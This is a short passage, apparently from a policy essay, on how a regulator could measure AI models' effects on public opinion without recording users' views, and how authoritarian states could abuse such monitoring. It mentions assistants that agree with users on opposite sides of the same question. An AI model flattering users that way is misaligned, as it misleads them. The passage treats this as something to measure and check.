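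A regulator can remove part of this danger by measuring what assistants do instead of what users believe. It could check whether an assistant agrees with users who take opposite sides of the same question, without recording anyone's opinion. It could also keep measurement separate from the power to act, as statistical offices publish crime figures without running the police, and let outsiders inspect the definitions. These safeguards depend on institutions that some countries don't have. A government that already controls what newspapers print could easily turn a programme that monitors AI's effects on public opinion into another means of controlling that opinion.
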